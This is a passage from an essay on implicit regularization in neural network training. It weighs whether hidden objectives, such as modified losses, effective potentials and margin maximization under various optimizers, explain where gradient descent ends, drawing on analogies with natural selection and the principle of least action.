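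The steps in deep learning are often too large for these expansions. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in typical full-batch training, the largest curvature S climbs until it reaches 2/h, the threshold beyond which gradient descent on a parabola diverges. A vision transformer (a network for images) trained with a step size of 0.01 reached this threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. Once S reaches the threshold, the weights swing back and forth along the most curved direction with growing amplitude. If the amplitude is x, the gradient averaged over the two sides of the swing is approximately ∇L + (x²/2)∇S, so the swings push the weights toward lower curvature until S falls back below 2/h and the swings shrink. Cohen and colleagues average out the swings to get a smooth path, the central flow, which accurately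 predicted the long-term course of training for a variety of networks. The strength of its curvature penalty, x²/2, varies during training with the size of the swings. They also found that Barrett and Dherin's modified loss improves only slightly on plain gradient flow before the swings begin and fails afterwards, when most of the departure from gradient flow occurs. Barrett and Dherin had taken their own experiments to suggest that their approximation covers much of the range of step sizes used in practice.

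### Training on mini-batches

Designers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient at each step on a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, instead of the whole training set. One pass through all the mini-batches is an epoch. Smith, Dherin and colleagues extended the backward error analysis to SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021).

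Suppose there are two batches with losses L₁ and L₂, whose average is L. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients and H₁ and H₂ their matrices of second derivatives. A step on the first batch moves the weights by −hg₁, so the second step uses a gradient measured at a slightly different place. After both steps the weights are at

w − h(g₁ + g₂) + h²H₂g₁,

up to terms of order h³. In the opposite order, the last term is h²H₁g₂. Neither H₂g₁ nor H₁g₂ is in general the gradient of a function, but their sum is the gradient of the dot product g₁·g₂. Averaging over the two orders therefore restores a modified loss. For m batches, Smith and colleagues show that the average position after one epoch, taken over all orders of the batches, follows gradient flow on

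L + (h/4m) Σ|∇L_k|² = L + (h/4)|∇L|² + (h/4m) Σ|∇L_k − ∇L|²,

where L_k is the loss on batch k. The second term on the right is Barrett and Dherin's penalty. The third penalizes places where the batches disagree about which way to go. With small batches and sufficiently diverse gradients, Smith and colleagues find that the expected size of the whole penalty is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

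This modified loss can have a different minimum from the original loss. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two batches with losses ½w² and (3/2)(w − 1)². Their average is lowest at w = 0.75, where neither batch's loss is at its minimum. With a step size of 0.1, the modified loss is lowest at 0.767. If training uses the two batches in random order in each epoch, the average weight at the end of an epoch settles at 0.770. The modified loss accounts for most of the shift from 0.75.

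In the example, where training settles also depends on the order of the batches, which the average doesn't show. Training settles at 0.811 if it always uses the first batch first, and at 0.730 if it always uses that batch second. Smith and colleagues stress that their result concerns the average and not single runs, although they find one schedule in which a single run follows the modified loss to the same accuracy. That schedule uses the batches in some order for one epoch and in the reverse order for the next. Their result also requires the step size multiplied by the number of batches to be small, which they call an extreme approximation. With 50,000 images in batches of 128 and a step size of 0.1, this product is about 39.

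Like the full-batch penalty, the mini-batch penalty does not break the tie between zero-loss solutions. When a network fits every training example, the gradient on every batch is zero, so the disagreement between batches is also zero. Smith and colleagues note that the modified loss then has the same global minima as the original. The shift from 0.75 to 0.767 was possible only because no weight fitted both batches.

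The mini-batch penalty also depends on how the designer draws the batches. Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where each batch is a piece of the graph. Before training, the disagreement term differed by orders of magnitude between four ways of choosing the pieces, and it was lowest when they chose the nodes at random. They then removed the term by combining the gradients of all random pieces into a single update. With plain SGD on a large benchmark graph, test accuracy was 77.7% with separate updates and 70.9% with combined ones. With Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's step, the figures were 83.2% and 83.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Combining the gradients also reduces the number of updates per epoch, so the drop under plain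 SGD cannot be attributed to the missing penalty alone. Even so, the study illustrates that the hidden objective in such training depends partly on the sampling scheme, not only on the network and its data.

### Noise that persists at zero loss

A penalty of this kind can rank zero-loss solutions only if the gradients on individual examples do not vanish there. Label noise, which randomly changes the desired outputs during training, keeps them from vanishing. In the two-weight model, suppose each step uses the desired output 1 + ε, where ε is drawn anew each time as +σ or −σ with equal probability. The error at each step is then ab − 1 − ε, which is not zero even when ab = 1.

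Each step still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − h²e², where e is now the noisy error. Since the average of e² is at least σ², the difference shrinks on average by a fraction of at least h²σ² per step. With h = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, that is at least 0.25% per step. If training starts on the zero-loss curve at (2, 0.5), where the difference is 3.75, its expected value after 1,000 steps is below 0.31. The label noise makes the weights jitter around the curve and drift along it toward (1, 1), the flattest zero-loss solution and the one with the smallest weights. Without the noise, they would stay at (2, 0.5).

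The modified loss predicts this drift. On the curve ab = 1, the average squared length of the noisy gradient is σ²(a² + b²), so the penalty is (h/4)σ²(a² + b²), which is smallest at (1, 1). Vardi's formula now applies, with a² + b² as the function R. This is the vindicator's best case so far outside linear models, because the noise moves training from one perfect fit to another that is better as measured by R, and the starting point no longer matters.

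The drift requires fresh noise at every step. If a dataset contains some wrong labels, a large enough network can fit those too, and the gradients vanish again. The general theory of the drift is also limited, since according to Cohen and colleagues, existing analyses of SGD's average path apply only in limiting regimes, such as vanishing step sizes, and only once the loss is near zero.

Which solution the noise selects depends on how evenly it is spread across the network's outputs, as Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) worked out in *Neural Thermodynamics* for a two-layer linear network. When the label noise is equally strong in every output, the total curvature at the optimum of the mini-batch modified loss equals the lowest total curvature of any solution that minimizes the original loss, so the noise selects the flattest solution. When the label noise is uneven, the selected solution can be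 arbitrarily sharp. For a network that should copy two inputs to two outputs, their formula gives a total curvature of 8, the lowest possible, when both outputs are equally noisy, and about 18.7 when the noise in one output has a hundredth of the variance of the noise in the other. They conclude that SGD has no inherent preference for flatter minima.

### Effective potentials and circulating weights

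If the noise never dies out, the weights never come to rest, and we can ask instead where they spend their time. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, modeled SGD as gradient flow with continual random kicks. The strength of the kicks depends on a quantity T, the step size divided by twice the batch size, and their directions depend on how the gradients of different examples vary. Chaudhari and Soatto assume that this process has a unique steady state, in which the probability ρ(w) of finding the weights near w no longer changes, and define an effective potential

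Φ(w) = −T log ρ(w),

which is low where the weights spend most of their time. They prove that training steadily lowers the average of Φ minus T times the entropy of the weights' distribution, a measure of how widely the distribution is spread.

We can learn little from this theorem alone about what training favors. Any steady state minimizes a quantity built this way from its own logarithm, and a general result about memoryless random processes already guarantees that the quantity never rises. Gould and Lewontin's complaint about explanations that cannot fail would therefore apply. But Chaudhari and Soatto also give the theory content by showing how to derive Φ from the gradient of the loss and the pattern of the noise, without first observing the steady state. They prove that Φ equals the loss if and only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and at every setting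 of the weights.

A small case makes the difference concrete. Let the loss be w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂², which treats the two weights alike. If both weights receive equally strong, independent kicks, the effective potential is the same function. If only w₁ receives kicks, solving for the steady state gives

Φ = 2w₁² + 8w₁w₂ + 14w₂²,

which is seven times as steep along w₂ as along w₁. The weights also circulate. On top of the random motion, the process carries them around ellipses on which Φ is constant, with velocity (2w₁ + 7w₂, −w₁ − 2w₂). Even in the steady state, therefore, they do not settle at the lowest point of either function. The potential fixes how often the weights visit each place, but it does not fix how they move between places.

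Chaudhari and Soatto argue that the noise in deep networks is far from isotropic. In small image classifiers, they found it confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. To look for circulation, they trained a small network on reduced MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and analyzed the frequencies in the path of its weights. They found slow, persistent rhythms where purely random motion would have shown none. This fits the theory, but such rhythms are not themselves closed loops. The general theorem about loops also needs an assumption borrowed from thermodynamics, that the part of the motion not explained by the potential neither concentrates nor disperses the weights.

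Parker could compare an observed duration with a single best value, but a network in this regime has no final state, only a distribution over weight settings and a pattern of motion among them. The effective potential could still explain why some settings are more common than others. But this objective depends on the shape of the noise, and when it differs from the loss, it can favor settings that do not minimize the loss.

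### Entropic loss and free energy

The later paper *Neural Thermodynamics*, by Ziyin and colleagues, carries the comparison with thermodynamics further. For each batch, they look for a function whose gradient flow reproduces one finite step on that batch. Averaging these functions over the batches gives the loss plus (h/4) times the mean squared batch gradient, which is Smith and colleagues' modified loss. Ziyin and colleagues call it an entropic loss because they interpret the added term as the part of each step that training cannot reverse. They keep only the first power of the step size and assume that the third derivatives of the loss are bounded.

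Ziyin and colleagues use the entropic loss to study symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss the same. In the two-weight model, doubling a and halving b is a symmetry, since ab does not change. Many networks have such symmetries, and each produces a continuous family of equally good solutions. They prove that the added term breaks every continuous symmetry that changes the overall size of the weights. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the average squared gradient must be the same in every layer at any local minimum of the entropic loss, unless the designer also penalizes large weights. In the two-weight model with label noise, the same balance requires a² = b², which again picks out (1, 1).

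Ziyin and colleagues prove that when two separately trained deep linear networks learn the same task from differently transformed data, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and scaling, at the global minimum of the entropic loss. Infinitely many other solutions have the same training loss but lack this property. A penalty on the size of the weights selects solutions without the universal match. In experiments, Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on randomly transformed MNIST images and found almost perfect alignment between every pair of layers. Two large image networks of different sizes, trained on ImageNet, were only partly aligned.

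These theorems describe the minima of the entropic loss, but experiments are needed to show that training moves toward them. When Ziyin and colleagues cut the step size partway through training an image classifier, the gradients grew, as expected if the larger steps had been keeping them small. A second cut had little effect. In a two-layer linear network whose curvature increased during training, the added term explained the early phases but not the last, when both the curvature and the added term rose. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this to higher-order effects of the step size. Their theory covers only exact symmetries, although networks without exact symmetries behaved similarly in their experiments.

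Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, propose a different objective, free energy. In physics, a system held at a fixed temperature and volume settles where its free energy, U − TS, is lowest, with U its internal energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. Population geneticists have a similar quantity, called free fitness. Sadrtdinov and colleagues take U to be the average training loss once training has stabilized and S to be the entropy of the weight distribution. They estimate the temperature from the behavior of training, whereas Chaudhari and Soatto set it from the step and batch sizes.

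They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at many fixed step sizes, keeping the length of the weight vector constant, and measured U and S for each. For each step size, they then chose a temperature at which U − TS is lower for that step size than for any other tested. This choice guarantees the minimum, as they acknowledge, so the test is whether such a temperature exists over a wide range of step sizes and rises steadily with step size.

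This test can fail. Suppose three step sizes give entropies of 0, 1 and 2. If the losses are 1, 2 and 4, any temperature between 1 and 2 makes the middle step size the best. If the losses are 1, 3 and 4, no temperature works, because the middle step size beats the first only at temperatures above 2 and the last only at temperatures below 1. In the smaller networks, which could not fit all the training images, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a suitable temperature throughout the range they analyzed, and it rose with the step size. They left out the smallest step sizes, at which training had not yet stabilized, and the largest, at which it resembled a random walk.

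This gives the free-energy hypothesis only modest support. A standard physical system minimizes its free energy over all possible distributions, but the comparison covers only those that training produced at other step sizes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also warn that the entropy estimates may be biased in spaces with so many dimensions. The experiments vary neither the batch size nor the optimizer.

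Larger networks, which can fit all the training images, behaved like the smaller ones at moderate step sizes. At small step sizes, the loss and entropy kept falling, and the estimated temperature decayed toward zero. At zero temperature the free energy U − TS is just the loss, so minimizing it doesn't explain why training reached one zero-loss solution rather than another.

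## The second view: the objective only redescribes the dynamics

Someone can accept every theorem about hidden objectives and still deny that the objectives explain where training ends. On this view, the data, the starting point and the update rule explain the outcome, and the hidden objective only restates it in terms of optimization. The view is a reconstruction from the work of two groups, neither of which claims that hidden objectives never explain anything. Theorists who study the limits of implicit regularization provide one argument for it, and researchers who want to explain networks by their training history provide its alternative form of explanation.

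### An objective for every outcome

Whatever weights training reaches, some function has its minimum there. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, investigated which networks have a hidden objective. They noted in a footnote that the question is trivial if the objective can depend arbitrarily on the dataset, because we can set it to 0 at the weights that gradient flow returns on that dataset and to 1 everywhere else. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, describe a similar function, with one value at the endpoint that gradient flow reaches from a given start and a higher value elsewhere.

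In the toy network, whose zero-loss solutions are the pairs of weights that sum to 2, training from (0, 0) ended at (1, 1). Let R be 0 at (1, 1) and 1 everywhere else. Training then ends at the solution that minimizes R subject to zero loss, as Vardi's formula requires. If training had ended at (5, −3), we could have set R to 0 there instead, and the formula would still have held. The bare claim that a run minimized some hidden function is true of every possible run, so we learn nothing from it.

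The trick fails once we need a single function for all datasets. Suppose the desired output changes from 2 to 4. Training from zero now ends at (2, 2), but R is 1 at every zero-loss solution, so it doesn't favor any of them. Setting R to 0 at every point that training from zero reaches on some dataset doesn't fix this, because training from zero can reach any point, and R would then be 0 everywhere. For example, training on a single example with inputs (3, 7) and desired output 58 ends at (3, 7).

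Zhang and colleagues define a weak and a strict standard for a function that does not depend on the data. The weak standard requires that, for every dataset and every start, no solution has a lower value than the endpoint. A constant function meets this standard because ties are allowed. The strict standard rules out ties, and distance from the start meets it in linear regression.

A subtler version of the problem can arise when researchers fit an objective to trained weights. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this when training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so that the gradient of the loss is not zero. If the weights minimize the loss plus some penalty, the penalty's gradient must cancel the loss gradient, so we can search a family of penalties for the one that comes closest to cancelling it. Rudoler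 and colleagues call the minimum of the loss plus the penalty hypothetical, because training used only the loss.

For example, take the loss ½(w₁ − 1)² + 2(w₂ − 1)². Starting from (0, 0), gradient flow reaches w₁ = 1 − e⁻ᵗ and w₂ = 1 − e⁻⁴ᵗ at time t. If training stops at t = 1, the weights are (0.632, 0.982), and the penalty's gradient has to be (0.368, 0.073) to cancel the loss's gradient. With the penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), which has the same strength for both weights, the best fit is λ = 0.22. It accounts for 48% of the squared length of the loss's gradient, which is how Rudoler and colleagues score a fit. If each weight has its own strength, strengths of 0.58 and 0.075 fit perfectly. But we could find a perfect fit wherever training stopped, as long as neither weight was zero, because there are two equations and two adjustable strengths. Rudoler and colleagues choose the family of penalties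 beforehand, and they warn that a close fit alone does not show that training with the penalty would recover the original model.

### What the proofs derive from what

The objectives in the linear theorems are not trivial in this way, but a defender of the second view can still argue that they follow from the dynamics rather than explain them. For example, Vardi and Shamir study a single neuron whose output depends on w·x. They prove that if the output always rises with w·x and gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution nearest the start. As in the linear proof, every update is a sum of multiples of the input vectors, and the nearest solution is the only one that such updates can reach. No training step computes the distance from the start, which appears only in the minimization problem with which Vardi and Shamir compare the endpoint.

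Natural selection doesn't calculate fitness either, but differences in fitness affect which variants spread. Differences in length among zero-loss solutions don't affect which one gradient descent reaches, because it follows the slope of the loss to one of them without passing through the others.

Training with an explicit penalty is different. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), if a designer adds a vanishingly small penalty on the weights and trains without a time limit, training first brings the loss to its final value and then shrinks the weights while the loss stays there. In the regression example with inputs (1, 2) and desired output 5, a run from (3, 0) first reaches about (3.4, 0.8) and then slides along the line of zero-loss solutions to (1, 2). The penalty pushes the weights along this line, and without it there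 is no second stage.

Changing the update rule also shows that the hidden objective depends on the dynamics. Suppose the designer makes every step in w₂ four times smaller. From (0, 0), each update is now a multiple of (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 2), and training ends at (2.5, 1.25). Among the solutions, this point minimizes w₁² + 4w₂² instead of the sum of squares. The designer changed the hidden objective by changing the steps, and could not have changed it directly. Similarly, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height.

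### Least action

Physicists and philosophers have argued over a similar question since the eighteenth century. Newton's law gives the path of a moving body from the forces on it at each moment. The principle of least action gives the same path by comparing whole paths. Each path's action is the body's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time, and in simple cases the actual path has the lowest action of all paths between the same endpoints.

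Suppose a ball leaves a hand and returns to it two seconds later, and gravity is 10 m/s². For paths whose height at time t is at(2 − t), which peak at a metres after one second, the action per kilogram is (4a² − 40a)/3. It is −32 for a peak of 4 metres, −33.3 for 5 metres and −32 for 6 metres, so the principle of least action gives 5 metres. Newton's law gives the same height. The ball's upward velocity falls by 10 m/s every second, so it must leave the hand at 10 m/s to return after two seconds, and it rises 5 metres.

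Because the principle refers to where the path ends, the end can seem to determine from the start which path the ball takes. *Between Laws and Models*, a philosophical study of this kind of mechanics, reports that purpose dominated philosophical discussion of such principles from Maupertuis's theological arguments in the eighteenth century to the physicist Max Planck's advocacy of them. Planck thought this principle perhaps came closer than any other general law of physics to the ideal goal of theory. Leibniz proposed as a guiding principle that the actual world is the best of all possible worlds, the doctrine Voltaire gave to Dr. Pangloss.

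The reply in *Between Laws and Models* relies on the mathematics, not on a general objection to purposes in nature. The minimum principle is equivalent to differential equations derived from it, and these suggest ordinary causes acting from moment to moment. According to *A dialectical view of the variational principles of mechanics* (2008), empiricist philosophers gradually reduced the principles to aesthetic and economic interest. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) reports that physicists now generally accept least action only as a mathematical tool equivalent to the equations of motion. *Physical Determination of the Action* (2013) contains a counterpart to the triviality argument. It recounts that Euler claimed no validity for his quantity beyond the cases he had examined, and that, given the equations of motion, one can construct many other functions of the same sort.

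A defender of the second view can say that the norm of the weights is related to gradient descent as the action is to Newton's law. The comparison helps, but equivalence holds in both directions, so it cannot by itself show which description is the explanation. The argument that Newton's law is the explanation needs the further premise that a ball's motion at each moment depends on the forces acting on it then. The corresponding premise for gradient descent, that each update depends on the gradient at the current weights, is plainly true.

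The hidden objective also differs from the principle of least action in that it leaves out most of what the dynamics determine. We can recover the ball's whole path from the principle, but only the endpoint of training from the objective. In the regression example, runs with step sizes of 0.05 and 0.15 take different routes to the same solution.

The principle of least action may also have a deeper basis in quantum mechanics, in which every possible path contributes to the outcome. Feynman tried to derive the principle from the way these contributions combine. Those of neighboring paths largely cancel, except near a path where small changes leave the action almost unchanged. If that is right, the alternative paths physically affect the outcome. Plain gradient descent has no counterpart to this, because the solutions it doesn't reach have no effect on the one it does.

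### Does selection maximize fitness?

Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that even natural selection, which does act on differences in fitness, does not reliably maximize fitness. He separates claims about where evolution stops from claims about the direction in which it moves, and claims about a population's average fitness from claims about whether each organism has the best available traits. Combining these distinctions gives four maximization principles, and Birch argues that none entails another.

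Sickle-cell anemia shows that selection can maximize average fitness without giving most individuals the fittest trait. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with no copies 0.9 and people with two copies 0.2. Selection brings the gene to a frequency of one in nine, where average fitness reaches its maximum of 0.911. At that frequency, only about 20% of newborns have one copy. About 79% have no copies and so no protection, and just over 1% have the disease.

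Even average fitness does not always rise. In 1964 the statistician Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness falls and evolution stops far from any peak, although selection is the only force acting. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring. When the fitness of a trait depends on how common it is, selection can hold a population at a minimum of average fitness.

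Defenders of maximization have often appealed to a 1930 theorem of R. A. Fisher's, which identifies a rate of change in average fitness that can never be negative. As Birch explains, the theorem covers only the change that would occur if the average effects of genes stayed constant while selection changed their frequencies. Those effects usually change too, and the total change can be negative. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that average fitness never falls, which is what its users had in mind. Hidden objectives require similar care, because in regression started from zero weights, the sum of squared weights grows during training even though it ends at the smallest value of any solution.

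Birch comes close to the triviality argument in discussing Grafen, whose optimization program supplied parts of the first comparison with training. Grafen proved that, without mutation, a population is at equilibrium exactly when every organism has the best available trait. The sickle-cell population has stable gene frequencies even though most of its members lack the best trait. Grafen's definition of equilibrium excludes it because selection still favors malarial resistance there. But the definition includes a population made up entirely of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene, although half of the next generation would have none or two. Grafen conceded that there seemed to be "an element of evasion" in this. We can make almost any maximization claim true by choosing a suitable definition of where a process stops.

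Birch still sees a use for optimality models in biology. Ecologists usually do not know the genes behind a complex behavior, so they bet that they can predict how it evolves without that knowledge. He thinks the bet is reasonable when ecologists use the models to generate hypotheses that they can then check against the genetics, but too weak to support claims to know evolutionary causes from the models alone. A theorist could use hidden objectives in the same modest way, to guess where training will end.

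### Explaining networks by their history

Some researchers want to explain neural networks by their training history. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues for this approach in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She criticizes the habit of examining only the finished network. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable, until Darwin's study of how such behavior evolved made clear that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird. Similarly, Saphra argues, a structure in a finished network may be a vestige or a side effect of training, and its presence at the end shows little about the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others.

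Her own example concerns text classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They fell into distinct clusters, and those in the same cluster behaved similarly on new kinds of input. Saphra and her coauthors suspected that each cluster occupied its own basin in the loss surface, where training could become trapped. But the finished networks also fit a less interesting explanation, that some runs were slower and would eventually have moved to the better cluster. They checked earlier stages of training and found that networks near the center of a cluster became more strongly tied to it, although some others did move to a better one.

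Saphra adds two qualifications in The Gradient. Observing training is not enough for causal claims, which require interventions, and some claims need no history. For example, we can find out that a neuron responds to a property by studying the finished network. In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. She adapts the geneticist Dobzhansky's remark about evolution to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent.

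Saphra also coauthored *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training dynamics. It proposes to measure progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training finishes, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Biderman and colleagues distinguish these abilities from understanding. One could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it.

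Biderman and colleagues discuss simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. They report evidence that networks first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models' predictions correlate first with the frequencies of single words, then of pairs and then of triples. This order could be evidence for a hidden objective that penalizes complexity, but Biderman and colleagues suggest that the real bias may be toward patterns that occur often in the training data, which in natural data happen to be simple. If so, a complexity penalty would describe networks trained on natural data well, but would fail on data in which the most common patterns were complicated.

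Simon and colleagues propose a whole science of this kind, which they call learning mechanics. In physics, researchers often have to infer the laws of motion from observations, whereas in deep learning the update rule is known and every weight and gradient can be recorded, so the difficulty is the system's complexity. Simon and colleagues accept that deep learning has an implicit bias toward simple functions that do well on new data, but argue that researchers will have to study training closely to work out how it arises. They list as an open problem whether deep networks minimize some precise notion of complexity among functions with low loss, without committing to a particular notion. They write that theorists have so far characterized the bias precisely only in highly specific settings.

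This programme only partly supports the second view. Its proponents treat a hidden objective as something that a theory of training might derive, and an objective derived this way could still be real and useful. But they reject the idea that one can explain a finished network just by finding a quantity that looks optimal.

### When a hidden objective is more than a label

The best reply to the second view is that equivalent descriptions can explain different things. Biderman and colleagues use temperature to illustrate how theories choose their basic quantities, since it may be basic in one theory and a measure of particle motion in a deeper one. Temperature still helps explain why a heated gas expands, even though it can be derived from particle motion. Likewise, the smallest norm may still explain something even though theorists derive it from the update rule. The steps of one run explain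 how that run reached (1, 2), while the smallest norm, as the vindicator argued, covers every run that starts from zero and settles.

But minimizing the function that is 0 at the outcome and 1 elsewhere also gives the right endpoint, and it explains nothing. A defender of hidden objectives therefore has to say why the norm explains the outcome when that function doesn't. Comparing the two suggests four conditions that an objective must meet to explain an outcome.

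The objective must be fixed before anyone sees the outcome. Biderman and colleagues cite Darwin, who examined a Madagascan orchid with a nectar spur almost 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a tongue of matching length must exist. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. In the early stopping example, the strengths 0.58 and 0.075 were labels when we read them off the final weights. But we can also calculate them in advance, because solving the flow gives a strength of a/(eᵃᵗ − 1) for a weight whose loss has curvature a. At t = 2 this formula gives 0.16 and 0.0013, which agree with the weights at that time, while the values fitted at t = 1 do not.

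The objective must also stay the same across datasets. Distance from the start meets this condition in linear regression, but the zero-one function does not meet it. The condition may be too strict in general, since Vardi and Shamir, as well as Zhang and colleagues, prove that some simple nonlinear networks have no useful objective that meets it. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for a function that depends on the data in some simple way. The formula for early stopping is an example, since the curvatures come from the data but the rule for using them does not change. The condition has to rule out choosing a new function for every dataset.

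An objective that explains more than the dynamics should be simpler than they are. We can write down the zero-one function only if we already know the final weights, and a large network has billions of them. The sum of squares takes one line, but so does the update rule, and a defender of the second view can fairly say that the rule, the data and the starting weights make an equally short description. In linear regression, the norm still has the advantage that we can use it to find the endpoint without following the training run. For a deep network, minimizing some function over all zero-loss solutions could easily be harder than training, which would remove that advantage.

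Finally, the objective must predict the effects of interventions, since a function can fit every past run and still fail when the designer changes something. In the regression example, the sum of squares still predicts the result when we change the desired output or choose another step size below 0.2. But when we shrink the steps in w₂, it predicts (1, 2), while training ends at (2.5, 1.25). A broader rule, which divides each squared weight by the relative size of that weight's steps, handles this change too. The condition therefore favors a rule that gives an objective for each training procedure, rather than a single function for all of them. Only experiments can settle whether an explicit penalty can replace the hidden objective.

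In nonlinear networks, even a change in step size can make a simple objective fail. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) finds that training with very small steps can favor simple structures such as small norms, and that this bias shifts as the steps grow. In the simple models it analyzes, the solutions with the smallest norm can differ from those with the lowest curvature, and neither kind does best on new data. The paper concludes that one implicit bias is not enough to explain good performance, though it studies only full-batch training and two biases.

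A defender of hidden objectives would then need a rule for how the objective changes with the step size. Simon and colleagues think that Cohen and colleagues' central flow largely provides one for full-batch training. But the strength of its curvature penalty depends on how widely the weights are oscillating, so we have to follow the dynamics to know what training is minimizing at any moment.

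## The third view: an optimum that is not an adaptation

Someone can accept that a hidden objective explains where training ends and still deny that the explanation is adaptationist. On this view, training from zero reaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights, so the optimum is real and describing it does more than relabel the dynamics. But an adaptation is a trait that exists because of a benefit it provided, and small weights provided no benefit during training. The view is a reconstruction, since none of the theorists whose results support it states it in these terms.

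In the regression example, the inputs are (1, 2), the desired output is 5, and training from zero ends at the weights (1, 2). If the rule that generated the data adds the first input to twice the second, these weights are right for every new input. If the rule instead multiplies the first input by 5, it still gives 5 for the inputs (1, 2). The training data, the loss and every step of gradient descent are therefore the same, and training again ends at (1, 2). But for the new inputs (1, 0), the model gives 1 when the right answer is 5. Gradient descent reaches the smallest weights that fit the training data, whether or not they help on new data.

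Natural selection cannot act on the future either. An organism's traits reflect what worked for its ancestors and may fail when the environment changes. The training data correspond to the ancestral environment, but small weights had no advantage there. A thick coat can evolve in a cold climate because animals with thinner coats leave fewer offspring, whereas every zero-loss solution fits the training data equally well, however large its weights.

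Classification is a harder case for the third view, because the loss never reaches zero and depends on the margin. In the earlier problem with label-signed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), weights of length 10 give an exponential loss of 0.00026 along the max-margin direction (1, 0.5) and 0.00085 along (1, 1). Among long weight vectors of equal length, the widest margin gives the lowest loss, so one could argue that training selects wide margins for their effect on the loss.

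This comparison keeps the length of the weights fixed, where length is the square root of the sum of their squares. This measure comes from gradient descent and does not appear in the loss. Other training rules give different measures of length.

### A different margin for each training rule

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest change in any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is sign descent. If we measure distance by the sum of the changes, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent. All three are forms of steepest descent and differ only in their norm, the way they measure the size of a step.

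Suppose a classification problem has one example, whose label-signed input is (2, 1). If the weights start at zero, gradient descent moves them along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). Each rule classifies the example correctly and drives the loss toward zero. The table gives the example's score when we scale each direction to size 1 under each of three measures of size.

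| Training rule | Direction | Size = straight-line length | Size = largest weight | Size = sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule has the widest margin by its own measure and a narrower one by the others. Gunasekar and colleagues proved more generally that, for linearly separable data and losses like the logistic loss, steepest descent in any norm maximizes the margin in that norm. The choice of norm affects predictions. For the new input (1, −1.5), the gradient descent direction gives a positive score and the sign descent direction gives a negative one. Which answer is right depends on the rule that generated the data, and neither procedure was given any information about that rule beyond the one example.

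In regression, a designer can choose the hidden objective almost freely by using mirror descent, which transforms the weights, takes the gradient step on the transformed weights, and then reverses the transformation. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that for any strongly convex function (one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), some version of mirror descent ends at the zero-loss solution where that function is lowest, provided it starts at the function's minimum and reaches zero loss. If the transformation is the logarithm, each step multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. On the regression example, this version starts at (1, 1) and ends at about (1.35, 1.82), while gradient descent from the same start ends at (1.4, 1.8).

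Some training rules have no such simple objective. For the squared loss, steepest descent in a general norm need not end at the solution nearest the starting point in that norm, even with infinitely small steps. AdaGrad, an optimizer that shrinks each weight's steps as its past gradients accumulate, converges to a direction that depends on the starting point and step size, even with the logistic loss.

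### Adam and Muon

Designers train most large models with Adam or, more recently, Muon. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and moves the weight by the average gradient divided by the square root of the average square. A weight with a large gradient has a large divisor, so all the weights move at roughly the same speed, much as in sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that in linear classification Adam, like sign descent, maximizes the margin relative to the size of the largest weight.

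That proof leaves out a small constant ε, which Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are far below ε, the divisor is practically constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. With ε included, Adam therefore eventually approaches the ordinary max-margin direction. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes.

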